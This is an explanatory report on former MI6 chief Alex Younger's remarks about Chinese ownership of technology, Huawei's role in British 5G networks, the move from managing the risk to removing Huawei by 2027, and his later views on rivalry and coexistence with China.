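# Alex Younger on Chinese technology, Huawei and strategic dependence

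## The 2018 question about Chinese ownership of technology

Sir Alex Younger (1963–2026) was Chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, from 2014 to 2020. On 3 December 2018 he told an audience at the University of St Andrews that Britain had to decide how comfortable it was with Chinese ownership of technologies such as 5G mobile networks. British operators were then preparing to build these networks, and the largest of them already bought equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company and the world's biggest maker of telecoms equipment. Younger rarely spoke in public as Chief, and his answer on China was only a few sentences long. He returned to the subject in Munich early in 2019 and in interviews after he retired.

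### Career and interests

Younger earned a degree in economics and computer science at St Andrews and served as an army officer before joining MI6 in 1991. He worked in the Western Balkans in the 1990s and in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then ran the service's counter-terrorism work, according to the Associated Press obituary *Former MI6 spy chief Alex Younger has died aged 62* (ABC News, 2026). He was Chief from November 2014 to September 2020 (MI6, 2026), the longest anyone had held the post in half a century.

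In December 2020 Younger became a trustee of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. In *Sir Alex Younger KCMG*, its chairman, the Duke of Wellington (2026), remembered his enthusiasm for adopting technologies such as artificial intelligence early. Younger also took commercial work. ACOBA's *Younger, Alexander*, a record kept by the committee that vetted the jobs of former ministers and officials, lists an advisory post at Goldman Sachs and a partnership at Vega Cyber Associates, both from the summer of 2021, as well as his own consultancy and a commission with the intelligence company Recorded Future.

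Younger's last role was also the one closest to this subject. In January 2025 he joined the advisory board of Datenna, a Dutch company that sells intelligence on China's technology and economy (Datenna, 2025). Its software maps the links between Chinese companies, the Chinese state and the Chinese military, and its customers use it to screen investments and apply export controls. Demand for the software grows with concern about Chinese technology, so from 2025 Younger had a stake in that concern. Readers of his last interviews should know about this role, though it has no bearing on what he said in 2018 as a serving official.

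### 5G, Huawei and the Five Eyes

The core of a mobile network identifies users, routes calls and data, and calculates bills. The access network consists of the masts and radio equipment that connect phones to the core. In earlier generations the sensitive functions stayed in the core, so an operator that distrusted a supplier could use its equipment only in the access network. In 5G some of those functions move towards the masts. The Australian Government (2018) expected the distinction between the two parts to disappear over time, and said it had found no combination of technical controls that dealt with the risk well enough. It also expected 5G to connect electricity and water systems, industrial controls and driverless vehicles, which makes a failure or an act of sabotage more harmful.

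In Britain, BT, EE, Vodafone and Three were all Huawei customers, according to TechRadar (2018). A special laboratory tested the company's equipment under the supervision of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber security. Britain's choice also mattered to the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement.

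### What Younger said at St Andrews

Younger gave a prepared speech and then took questions, and press reports combined the two. In the speech, *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*, he described opponents who probe a country's defences by means short of war, such as cyber attacks and misinformation. His main example was Russia, which had used a nerve agent in Salisbury that March. He said that because these opponents were exploiting modern technology in new ways, "we've got to innovate faster than they can". He did not name China or Huawei in the prepared speech.

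According to the BBC's report of the event, *Alex Younger*, someone asked him afterwards about China's role in building 5G networks. He replied that Britain had to decide how comfortable it would be with "Chinese ownership of these technologies" and platforms when "some of our allies have taken a quite definite position". He added that the country needed to discuss the matter, which was "not wholly straightforward".

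The government published only the speech, so the newspapers are the record of this answer. Their wording differs a little, but the meaning is the same in every version. TechRadar has the same words as the BBC. A Financial Times report, which ran in Dublin as The Irish Times' *Head of MI6 warns of Huawei security concerns*, has "a very definite position". This avoids the ambiguity of "quite definite", which in British English can mean either fairly or entirely definite. Sengupta (2018), in The Independent's *'Power, money and politics is going east'*, left out the sentence on ownership and gave the last remark as "It is not going to be straightforward".

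Some headlines went further than Younger did. The BBC's used the verb "questions", which fits, but others used "warns", including Brown (2018), *China May Dominate Key Emerging Technologies, Britain's Spy Chief Warns*, in the Chinese business outlet Caixin. The strongest headline over the same quotation was *MI6 Head Joins USA, Warns Against Huawei*, from the trade site ChannelNews. Within days, *To Ban or to Banbury?*, a commentary from RUSI, the think tank Younger later joined, stated as fact that he had warned against using Huawei in Britain's 5G network.

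No report quotes Younger advising Britain to keep Huawei out, which is what a warning against the company would have meant. He said that Britain had a hard choice to make. The milder headlines do have some basis, because a spy chief who publicly questions a supplier is not neutral. The Financial Times also reported, in its own words, that he thought 5G would make Huawei's equipment harder to monitor.

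### What the allies had done by then

Younger did not say which allies he meant. The Financial Times report named the United States, New Zealand and Australia, and described all three as banning Huawei from future 5G networks, though only Australia had gone as far as a ban.

On 23 August 2018 the Australian Government told its network operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect a 5G network if they used vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The announcement named no company, but Huawei's Australian arm said the same day, in a statement carried by Engadget (2018), that the government had told it that Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, could not provide 5G technology to the country.

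In New Zealand, the mobile company Spark had to notify the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), the country's signals intelligence agency, before it put Huawei equipment into its 5G access network. On 28 November, five days before Younger spoke, the agency's head told Spark that the plan would raise significant national security risks. This stopped the plan under New Zealand law, as Spark explained in *GCSB declines Spark's proposal to use Huawei 5G equipment* (2018), but GCSB (2018) described the regulatory process as still under way. The responsible minister, Andrew Little, said the technology was too risky and that Huawei's nationality had not decided the matter, according to RNZ's *Minister* (2018).

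On 13 August 2018, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, President Trump signed section 889 of the annual defence act, which restricted what the US government could buy. The government's *Section 889 Policies* page shows that neither of the section's two parts had taken effect when Younger spoke. From August 2019 federal agencies could not buy systems that relied on the listed Chinese equipment, and from August 2020 they could not sign contracts with companies that used it. Private operators could still buy from Huawei, and some small American carriers did. Their purchases are evidence against Meyer's (2018) claim in the Fortune article *U.S. Urges Other Countries to Shun Huawei, Citing Espionage Risk* that lawmakers had banned American telecoms firms from buying from Huawei in 2012. So is Engadget's account of a ban that covered only government staff, agencies and contractors.

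Woo and O'Keeffe (2018) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Washington Asks Allies to Drop Huawei* that American officials were also lobbying abroad, and had briefed governments and telecoms executives in Germany, Italy and Japan on the risks they saw in the company's equipment. Huawei answered that no one should encourage a government to act beyond its jurisdiction.

### Ownership, supply, operation and legal reach

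Huawei sold equipment to operators, who then owned it, so none of these governments was dealing with Chinese ownership of a network. Younger was speaking without a script, and it would be unfair to hold him to the strict meaning of "ownership". But the word can cover at least four different relationships, which call for different remedies. The distinctions here, and the two cases that test them, are this report's analysis of his question, not his own.

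The owner of a firm chooses its directors and decides what it makes, where it makes it, and whether to sell or close it. An equipment supplier has no such power over its customer, but it designs the hardware and writes the software, and the customer depends on it for updates, repairs and spare parts for years. Operating a system means running it from day to day, with the access this requires. Some British operators also paid Huawei to do this under "managed services" contracts. The NCSC (2020) later advised operators to have plans ready for leaving those contracts immediately.

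The last relation is legal reach, a state's power to give orders to a company because it is under that state's law. For Huawei the relevant statute is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in force since 28 June of that year. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to require that help, and Article 10 allows them to work abroad as well as at home. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the act amounts to a crime. On paper there are limits, since Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 lets people report abuses. But no article requires a court to approve a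 demand before a company has to meet it.

Tanner (2017) called the law's obligations ill-defined and open-ended in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, published on the legal blog Lawfare. A study in the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* found that the law put existing practice in writing and added new principles. If so, Chinese companies were open to such demands before 2017, and repealing the law would not free them. The NCSC treated Huawei as a high-risk vendor, the British government's term for a supplier whose equipment poses greater security risks, partly because Beijing could use the law to order the company to act in a way harmful to Britain.

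Huawei usually defended itself by citing its record. It denied helping Beijing to spy, and pointed out that it worked with security agencies around the world and sold to more than 500 operators in 170 countries. After the refusal in New Zealand, its deputy managing director there, Andrew Bowater, asked for a chance to address the concerns. RNZ's *Huawei NZ* (2018) reported his request under a headline quoting the company's line, "There has been no evidence of wrongdoing". This defence concerned past conduct, but the officials were worried about an order that Beijing had not yet given. Huawei also contested the legal point in 2018, when it gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which held that Chinese law does not empower the state to make manufacturers plant backdoors, or hidden ways into their equipment. The breadth of Article 7 makes that opinion hard to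 rely on, though the text of a law cannot show that Beijing would ever risk its largest telecoms exporter on such an order.

When a British operator fixes Huawei radios to its masts, Huawei supplies the equipment and may or may not operate it, but owns no part of the network. Huawei is within reach of Chinese law because its headquarters and many of its engineers are in China. A change of ownership would hardly matter. Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees, but if British pension funds bought every share, its software developers in Shenzhen would still have to obey Chinese law. Huawei's share ownership was therefore not an issue when Britain told operators in July 2020 to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

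Newport Wafer Fab, a chip plant in south Wales, is the opposite case. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, took full control of it. The site and its workforce were in Britain and under British law, but ownership gave Nexperia the power to decide which chips the plant would make, where its know-how would go and whether it stayed open. Chinese law could also reach the plant, but only through the parent company, so a change of owner would solve the problem. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the business, and an American company, Vishay, later bought it.

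For 5G, Younger's question depends on both supply and legal reach, that is, on whether a foreign state can give orders to a company whose equipment Britain cannot quickly replace. This matters more if the company also runs the system. Ownership in the strict sense is the right test for a factory or a takeover, but it is almost irrelevant for a radio mast. Younger may have been thinking of legal reach himself, since he told the same audience that China has "a different legal and ethical framework", though he was talking about data.

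One objection is that a test of this kind judges governments rather than companies. *5G and National Security*, a paper from the Brussels trade policy think tank ECIPE, argued that the Australian rules were rooted in distrust between states, and that future screening would assess a foreign state's hold over its vendors instead of the vendors themselves. This fairly describes Australia's test, which a Chinese company could not pass by behaving well, but it fits the British criteria less closely. The NCSC also weighed a vendor's engineering quality, past conduct and market share, and told operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor would be Chinese.

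Younger may instead have used "ownership of these technologies" to mean possession of the designs and the skill to make them. Sengupta's paraphrase, in which Younger spoke of 5G's reliance on Chinese know-how, supports this reading. If so, he was asking about supply, and the answer depends on who else can make the equipment and how well.

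## Huawei, security quality and the number of suppliers

On 15 February 2019, ten weeks after his St Andrews speech, Younger briefed reporters in Munich, where he was attending the annual security conference. He discussed both the quality of the equipment and the number of companies that could make it. At the time, the British government was reviewing the security of its telecoms supply chain, and Huawei had contracts with all four British mobile networks to test its 5G equipment.

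### The Munich remarks

The fullest account of the briefing is Bloomberg's *Spy Chief Says Outright Huawei Ban Might Not Be Right for U.K*. Carrel (2019) reported much the same words for Reuters in *It's complicated, says Britain's MI6 spymaster on Huawei 5G issue*. Asked whether Britain meant to manage the risks of Huawei instead of banning it, Younger said the issue was "more complicated than in or out". He did not claim to have the answer and wanted "a proper conversation" about it. He also said that each country had a sovereign right to work out its own position, and that he had not "personally felt" any pressure from Britain's Five Eyes allies, though "personally" leaves open whether ministers had.

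Younger argued that Britain should take a "principles-based approach". The first principle was to insist on the highest quality in any technology it used, above all in security, and this had "got nothing to do with the country of origin". Britain should also avoid a monopoly supplier of critical national infrastructure and aim for "the maximum diversity". Finally, he raised "some practical points about the number of vendors who exist at the moment". He did not spell out where this led, but the principle of diversity counts against relying heavily on Huawei and, where there are only a few vendors, also against banning one of them.

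Bloomberg called this the strongest hint yet that Younger would not press for a ban. The forecasting company Stratfor, in *U.K.: London Signals a Challenge to Washington's Hard Line on Huawei* (2019), interpreted him as suggesting that Britain could take a softer line than the United States. Both readings were inferences. Younger had not asked for a ban in December, so he was not withdrawing an earlier demand.

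His emphasis did change between December, when he asked about Chinese ownership, and Munich, where he offered a rule that ignored nationality. But his words about country of origin were part of the principle of quality, and neither report says he called nationality irrelevant to the whole decision. His Munich remarks answer the parts of the 2018 question about how Britain should choose equipment and how many suppliers it should want, but not the part about a supplier that must obey Beijing.

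### What a quality test can catch

Britain already had a centre for testing the quality of Huawei's products, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, but its 38 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the NCSC approved their programme of work. The head of the NCSC chaired the centre's oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. In 2018 the staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators.

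A month after Younger's briefing, the board published the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. The board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier. It could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

The centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the newer software, but it still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, about 11 per cent of direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe variants,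 against Huawei's own coding rules. Some code even redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, which would mislead anyone checking it. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board thought it had set a budget without planning how to use it.

So Huawei was failing Younger's first principle, whatever its nationality. The defects came from ordinary bad engineering, and the NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. Any capable attacker could exploit such defects, and a quality test is good at finding them.

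An order from a government is harder to detect, because it may come after the test. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, but a supplier can send out a harmful update between evaluations. It can also stop sending updates, which inspecting the code would not reveal in advance.

Quality still has some bearing on the government risk, because Huawei's poor engineering weakened one of the main protections against tampering. The centre's staff read source code, which programmers write, but networks run binaries, the machine-readable files built from that code. With a well-run building process, the staff could build the software themselves and check that the result was equivalent to what Huawei had delivered, so a secret change would be likely to show. They tried this with four products and found Huawei's process too disorderly, so the board could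 not be confident that the code the staff had read was the code running in British networks.

The government later set out a test for vendors that names no country but still takes account of their home governments. *UK telecommunications* (Morgan, 2020), the ministerial statement that set out the first limits on Huawei, lists the quality of a vendor's engineering, the security laws of its home country, its ties to that state, and the state's ability to mount cyber attacks. This test is fuller than the one Younger gave reporters, and it covers the risk that his first principle misses.

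### From reliance to strategic dependence

Reliance on a foreign supplier becomes strategic dependence when the product is important and the buyer could not replace it quickly if someone cut off or abused the supply. With network equipment this can happen gradually. An operator buys radios from the cheapest or best maker, trains its engineers on them and stays with that maker for years. Rival makers lose sales, and some leave the market. By the time the buyer has doubts, few other suppliers remain, and they have little spare capacity.

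At that point the supplier's government has leverage even if it makes no threat. *Committing to Huawei for 5G risks establishing a dependency*, a 2019 RUSI comment, described how ministers considering any policy Beijing disliked would have "in the back of their minds" the worry that Beijing could threaten Britain's 5G networks.

Younger's point about the number of vendors was accurate. In *Huawei and 5G*, Drew (2020) counted Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei as the only contenders in the market. Jeremy Fleming, the head of GCHQ, later blamed Western decisions not to invest and said the conversation about 5G "was really lost a decade ago" (BBC, *GCHQ chief warns of tech 'moment of reckoning'*). BT and Vodafone both said they would need at least five years to remove Huawei's equipment (ITPro, *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*).

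An example with invented numbers shows how removing a supplier affects concentration and replacement time. Suppose a country has 20,000 mobile sites and three suppliers. Supplier A, which the government distrusts, equips 40 per cent of the sites, and B and C equip 30 per cent each. Each supplier can refit 1,000 sites a year on top of its normal work. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Here the score is 1,600 + 900 + 900, or 3,400.

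| Policy | Shares of A, B and C (%) | Concentration index | Years to replace A | Years to replace B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 | 4 | 3 |
| A capped at 35% | 35, 32.5, 32.5 | about 3,340 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| A removed | 0, 50, 50 | 5,000 | none left | 10 |

Removing A takes four years, because A has 8,000 sites and B and C can together refit 2,000 a year. After that the country no longer depends on A. But B now has 10,000 sites, and if it goes bankrupt or suffers a serious security failure, C needs ten years to replace it. Without the ban, A and C together would have needed three. The ban has therefore replaced dependence on A with greater dependence on B. That may well be a good exchange if A's government is hostile and those of B and C are friendly, and a new supplier would make it a better one. The cap reduces dependence on A much less than the ban does, but it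 also adds much less dependence on B.

### The case for managing the risk

The NCSC argued for a diversity of suppliers before Younger did. In 2018 it advised British operators against using equipment from ZTE. It wrote, in a letter reported by Computer Weekly, that controlling the risk from one vendor depends in large part on having equipment from others in the network. Five days after the Munich briefing, the centre's head, Ciaran Martin, told a conference in Brussels that a market with only a tiny number of options would be bad for security, "whether those options are western, Chinese, or from anywhere else". A dominant company would have little reason to take security seriously and would be a prime target, according to an account by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

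Martin also drew on the NCSC's experience of handling about 1,200 significant incidents, in which he had seen no pattern that put suppliers' country of origin among the main causes for concern. In remarks carried by Tech Monitor (2019), he said Russia had attacked British telecoms networks that, as far as he knew, contained no Russian equipment. *Britain managing Huawei risks, has no evidence of spying* (Stubbs and Foo, 2019) reported his view that Britain could manage the risk and had seen no malicious activity by the company.

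Robert Hannigan, who led GCHQ until 2017, went further that month in the Financial Times. He wrote that the NCSC had "never found evidence of malicious Chinese state cyber activity through Huawei", as quoted by Pearls and Irritations. He thought it "nonsense" to call any Chinese technology in any part of a 5G network an unacceptable risk, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former British surveillance head says calls to freeze Chinese companies out*. He wanted limits on where operators put foreign equipment, and enough suppliers to avoid a single point of failure or "potential leverage".

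This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to a lack of evidence, because British officials had spent years examining Huawei's code. But the board's report weakens it, because if the staff at Banbury could not match the code they read to the software in use, they could not rule out tampering with much confidence. The incidents Martin cites show that a hostile state can attack a network without having its own equipment in it, though such equipment might still help.

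### The case for exclusion

Sir Richard Dearlove, Chief of MI6 from 1999 to 2004, thought a clean record offered no reassurance. In TheArticle's *Former head of MI6*, he called Huawei's position in the network "a capability in the bank", which China would wait patiently to use if it needed to. He said the company could not refuse an order from the Chinese state. On this view, one should expect no spying before a crisis. The weakness of this argument is that no record could count in Huawei's favour, so it has to rest on China's intelligence law and Beijing's intentions.

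Gavin Williamson, the Defence Secretary, said in December 2018 that he had "grave, very deep concerns" about Huawei providing the British 5G network. He pointed to the precautions Australia and the United States were taking and said the Chinese state sometimes acted "in a malign way". PoliticsHome's *Gavin Williamson reveals security fears over Chinese tech giant role* presented his comments as following a "warning" from Younger. Williamson lost his post in 2019 over a leak about the government's discussions of Huawei, though he denied being the source.

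American officials conceded that there might be no evidence of wrongdoing so far, but they worried that Huawei could use a malicious software update for spying, and that the military uses of 5G made even a small risk too high. Australia made the more technical objection that keeping a vendor out of the core would not contain it in 5G. Opposition among Conservative MPs grew during 2020. In March, 38 of them defied their own government by voting for an amendment to remove high-risk vendors by the end of 2022.

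Critics of the British approach also had the stronger argument on timing. Inspection can find a flaw before an attacker uses it, but if Beijing ordered Huawei to withdraw support during a crisis, Britain would need years to respond. Britain can reduce that exposure only by giving Huawei a smaller share, or none.

### British decisions from 2020 to 2022

The government first chose to manage the risk. On 28 January 2020 Morgan, the Digital Secretary, announced that high-risk vendors must stay out of security-critical functions, including the core, and away from sensitive sites, and could supply at most 35 per cent of the access network. The NCSC applied this cap to both traffic and base stations, and gave operators three years to meet it. It said the figure balanced the risk from the vendor against the need for several suppliers.

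The NCSC's list of forbidden equipment also partly answers the Australian objection, because it is defined by function rather than location, so a core function remains closed to Huawei even if it moves out towards the masts. To reassure the allies, Morgan added that, according to GCHQ, the public 5G network had nothing to do with how Britain shared classified data. None of this satisfied the critics. Foreign Policy's *Britain Knows It's Selling Out Its National Security to Huawei* (2020) described the dangers of dependence as espionage, sabotage and blackmail.

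The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019, but in most cases the restrictions covered only goods with more than 25 per cent American content. Huawei had stockpiled components and replaced others with chips of its own design. On 15 May 2020 the United States restricted those chips too, by barring factories anywhere in the world from using American technology to make them for Huawei without a licence.

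According to the NCSC's analysis of the rule, Huawei could either redesign its products around other companies' chips, which was risky given its engineering record, or help build a chip industry without American tools, which normally takes decades. Either way, the staff at Banbury would have to judge unfamiliar products, possibly made with unknown tools. The centre was also on the blacklist because it was part of Huawei's British company, so Huawei apparently could not send it the affected equipment and designs to test.

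Ministers announced on 14 July 2020, in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The rules were less strict for full-fibre broadband, which had only two major suppliers, Nokia and Huawei. Younger's point about monopoly decided the outcome for fibre, because the NCSC judged that falling to one supplier would be more dangerous than keeping Huawei for a short transition. It wrote that "in almost any other circumstance" it would have recommended keeping Huawei's new equipment out of both 5G and full-fibre networks.

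The order had no legal force until Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which gave ministers power to control high-risk vendors. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) records that ministers used this power on 13 October 2022, when 35 operators received directions that immediately banned new Huawei installations in 5G and confirmed the 2027 deadline. Operators also had to remove Huawei from sites significant to national security by 28 January 2023, cut its share of full-fibre access to 35 per cent by 31 October, and remove it from the network core by 31 December. Ministers had pushed back the last two dates because a few operators risked causing outages.

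### Costs and progress by 2026

In 2020 the government estimated a cost of up to £2 billion and a delay to 5G of up to three years, according to Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*. The government also set aside an initial £250 million to bring in more suppliers. There appears to be no official figure for what operators have spent or how much equipment they have removed, so with a year left, nobody outside the industry and government can say with confidence whether all operators will meet the deadline.

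New equipment is coming from the remaining large vendors. In November 2026 VodafoneThree, formed by the merger of two former Huawei customers, announced that it was the first operator in the world to deploy a new Ericsson 5G radio (Jackson 2026, *VodafoneThree begin UK rollout of new AI-ready 5G Massive MIMO mobile network*). The rules are also still changing. In June the government responded to a consultation on revising its 2022 security code for operators (Jackson 2026, *Gov Publish Response to Revision of UK Telecommunications Security Code*). The European Union is at an earlier stage. The Commission proposed in January 2026 that operators phase out risky suppliers within 36 months, and member states have asked for more flexibility (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

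### What drove the reversal

The official explanation, the American chip rule, is convincing for the ban on new purchases. The government had said in January that further sanctions could change its assessment, and the NCSC's reasoning is detailed. The different treatment of fibre also fits a technical judgement better than a simple wish to please Washington.

It explains the removal of existing equipment less well. The NCSC was willing to keep overseeing the 5G equipment operators had already installed, and it warned that rapid removal of Huawei from all networks would be "perilous". A seven-year removal is not rapid, and old equipment without reliable upgrades has a limited life anyway. Still, politics probably influenced the decision. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, described the government as giving in to the United States and to many Conservative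 MPs, while DW's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks* (2020) noted the growing tension between Britain and China. American pressure also worked through the sanctions, which interrupted supply, as Britain had worried Beijing might, and made Huawei a supplier that Britain could no longer count on.

No public evidence shows that Younger influenced any of these decisions. The January 2020 policy resembles what he said in Munich, but the NCSC had made the case for diversity earlier and in more detail, and the official announcements credit its advice. Oliver Dowden, Morgan's successor, told Parliament that countries had become "dangerously reliant on too few vendors" (quoted in The Canary), a view British security officials had shared for years. Younger was still Chief in July 2020 and may have advised ministers in private. The public record does show that other people used his December answer as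 an argument against Huawei.

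## Rivalry with China and rules for coexistence

Younger left MI6 in September 2020, two months after ministers ordered Huawei out of 5G, and could then speak more freely about China. He gave interviews to the Financial Times that month and to Time magazine in October, and appeared on Today, the BBC's morning radio news programme, in March 2021. Across these interviews, he argued that hostility would grow and that there should be rules both sides could accept.

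### The forecast

On Today, Younger called China "the generational threat". He told Time that the Chinese government "will do whatever is in the interests of the Communist Party". He thought China was very unlikely to become more like the West as its economy matured, an idea he called "for the birds". He expected that, as growth slowed, the Party would shore up its legitimacy "by doubling down on nationalist ideology", and that rivalry would then grow and trust would fall.

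The claim about self-interest is hard to deny, but it predicts little by itself, because most ruling parties put their own survival first. To stay in power, the Chinese Communist Party has needed foreign markets and technology as well as patriotic feeling, and these needs can conflict. Self-interest also gives Beijing a reason to keep any bargain that suits it, so Younger's hopes for coexistence depend on this premise as much as his pessimism does.

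Events so far support Younger's view that growing wealth would not make China more liberal. Chinese incomes rose several times over after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, yet the Party abolished the presidency's term limits in 2018 and imposed a harsh security law on Hong Kong in 2020. But South Korea and Taiwan were authoritarian when they began to grow rich, and both became democracies. They also relied on American protection, which gave Washington an influence it never had over Beijing. "For the birds" has held up as a forecast for the 2020s, but it is too strong if it means that wealth never changes a regime.

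The link between slower growth and nationalism is weaker. The Party expanded patriotic teaching in the 1990s, when the economy was growing very fast. A weak economy can also make Beijing more conciliatory. In November 2023, with the Chinese property market in crisis, Xi Jinping flew to California to steady relations with President Biden and dined with American executives. Nationalism has grown under Xi while the economy has slowed, but he might have encouraged it anyway.

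Younger's forecast also leaves out the West's part in the loss of trust. Whatever their merits, American sanctions on Huawei gave Beijing grounds for suspicion, and a government has reason to prepare for hostility when its rivals call it inevitable.

### One planet, two systems

Younger told Time that two sharply different value systems would share the planet for the foreseeable future. He did not conclude that the West should cut itself off from China. He said the West had to be able to defend itself, but also needed "rules of coexistence, even when there is no love and precious little trust". He wanted to use the weight of global problems to force all sides into statesmanship.

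In March 2021, commenting on the British government's new review of foreign and defence policy, Younger summed this up as "One Planet: Two Systems". *What happens when Facebook pays for news?* (The Spectator Australia, 2021) summarised his view as being that the West should respond with technological innovation and stronger alliances, but avoid a second Cold War. The column also noted that the phrase echoes "One Country, Two Systems", the principle under which Britain handed Hong Kong back to China in 1997.

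Three days before the review came out, Britain had declared China to be in continuing breach of the Hong Kong treaty. Beijing governed Hong Kong, so Britain could do little except protest. But a rule between powers that do not govern each other can last, because each side can retaliate if the other breaks it.

Washington and Moscow had rules of this kind during the Cold War. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on how to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. Younger's idea of coexistence closely resembles these arrangements, though he presumably wanted to avoid other features of the Cold War, such as the proxy wars and the division of the world into separate economies.

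Younger gave Time no examples of the rules he had in mind, but Britain and China had already tried one for technology. In October 2015 they promised not to steal each other's trade secrets through cyber attacks for commercial advantage, a month after China and the United States made a similar promise. On 20 December 2018, seventeen days after Younger spoke at St Andrews, the British government accused hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security of breaking China's promise to Britain.

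This kind of theft is done in secret, and victims may not notice it for years, so the promise was easy to break and hard to enforce. Rules between distrustful states are more likely to hold when each side can see what the other is doing, or when a breach would quickly hurt both.

### Two cases for engagement

For years Western leaders defended engagement as a way to change China. President Clinton argued in 2000 that joining the World Trade Organization would bring the country economic freedom, and that political freedom would then be hard to hold back. Younger's argument counters this defence of engagement. If wealth does not make the Party more liberal, trade has strengthened a rival without changing it. A defender could reply that China would have become more hostile if the West had shunned it, though this cannot be tested.

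The other case for engagement rests on interest alone. David Morrison, a senior Canadian diplomat, made it to a parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca). He listed disagreements over forced labour and Hong Kong, and said Canada had to deal with China anyway because it was a consequential country. Diplomats, he said, believe "it's better to engage than not engage". This argument does not depend on China becoming more liberal, so Younger's forecast does not weaken it. Younger's call for rules of coexistence also supports engagement of this kind.

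Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said in a January 2022 speech, *Cooperation between China and US crucial for sustainability and prosperity*, that open dialogue was essential to rebuilding trust and to tackling threats such as pandemics and climate change. Younger expected very little trust and wanted rules that could work without it. His approach is the safer basis for planning, but it limits what governments can agree on, because some rules need inspections, and a state that suspects its rival of spying will not readily let inspectors in.

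A hawk could accept Younger's forecast that the Party will become more hostile but conclude that self-interest alone favours less contact, because every research partnership or supply contract may give the Party information or leverage. Whether that follows depends on the kind of contact. Buying 5G radios from a Chinese company creates a dependence that takes years to undo, while a telephone line between two governments creates almost none. "One Planet: Two Systems" allows for both restrictions and cooperation, but gives ministers no method for deciding which to apply in a particular case.

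### British policy in 2021, 2025 and 2026

The 2021 review also combined rivalry with cooperation. It called China a "systemic competitor" and the biggest state-based threat to Britain's economic security, but promised to pursue trade and work with Beijing on climate change. Its language on China was milder than Younger's, since its strongest warning was about Russia.

Labour came to power in 2024 promising to cooperate with China where it could, compete where it needed to and challenge where it must. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 described China as "a sophisticated and persistent challenge". A month later ministers opened a register of foreign influence and put Russia and Iran, but not China, in its stricter tier.

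Whether the government described China as a threat had legal consequences that autumn. Prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China between 2021 and 2023, both of whom denied it. The Director of Public Prosecutions then said that the government had not supplied evidence that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. Younger had used the word "threat" on national radio in March 2021, but a retired official's opinion could not substitute for the government's position.

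By 2026 the policy's trade and security aims were visibly in tension. According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), the government had sought better relations to improve trade and had approved plans for China's largest embassy in Europe, while repeatedly warning of Chinese spying. Both governments combined trade with suspicion, so the approach has survived a change of party. It resembles what Younger recommended, though ministers seem to have reached it by weighing trade against security case by case rather than by writing rules with Beijing.

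### The balloon and Chinese espionage

On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had passed over sensitive military sites. American forces then shot down three smaller objects over the United States and Canada. Younger said on Today on 14 February that China was putting the West under a "full press" of espionage, "by any means". The balloon itself did not necessarily surprise him, he said, but its brazenness did. The NZ Herald quoted him as saying China had made "a deep mistake" in underestimating the effect. He thought the affair was especially awkward for Xi, who was presenting China to developing countries as a protector of their security and America as reckless.

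In the same interview, he said that trust between Washington and Beijing was "plummeting to zero", that Britain was "in a competition" with China and that "we need to wake up to this" (Stone, 2023, *Britain must ‘wake up’ to China security challenges, ex-MI6 head says*). He also expected American investigators to search the wreckage for American parts. If they found any, he predicted, it would "rapidly deepen the tech divergence conversation", meaning the separation of American and Chinese technology. He did not ask for tighter controls. The NZ Herald's reporter added that Washington was already restricting China's access to advanced chips.

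Beijing said the large one was a weather balloon. It also accused the United States of flying more than ten balloons over China, which Washington denied. Two days after the interview, President Biden said the three smaller objects were most likely private or scientific. In June, the Pentagon said it believed the Chinese balloon had collected no intelligence while crossing the United States, partly because of American countermeasures.

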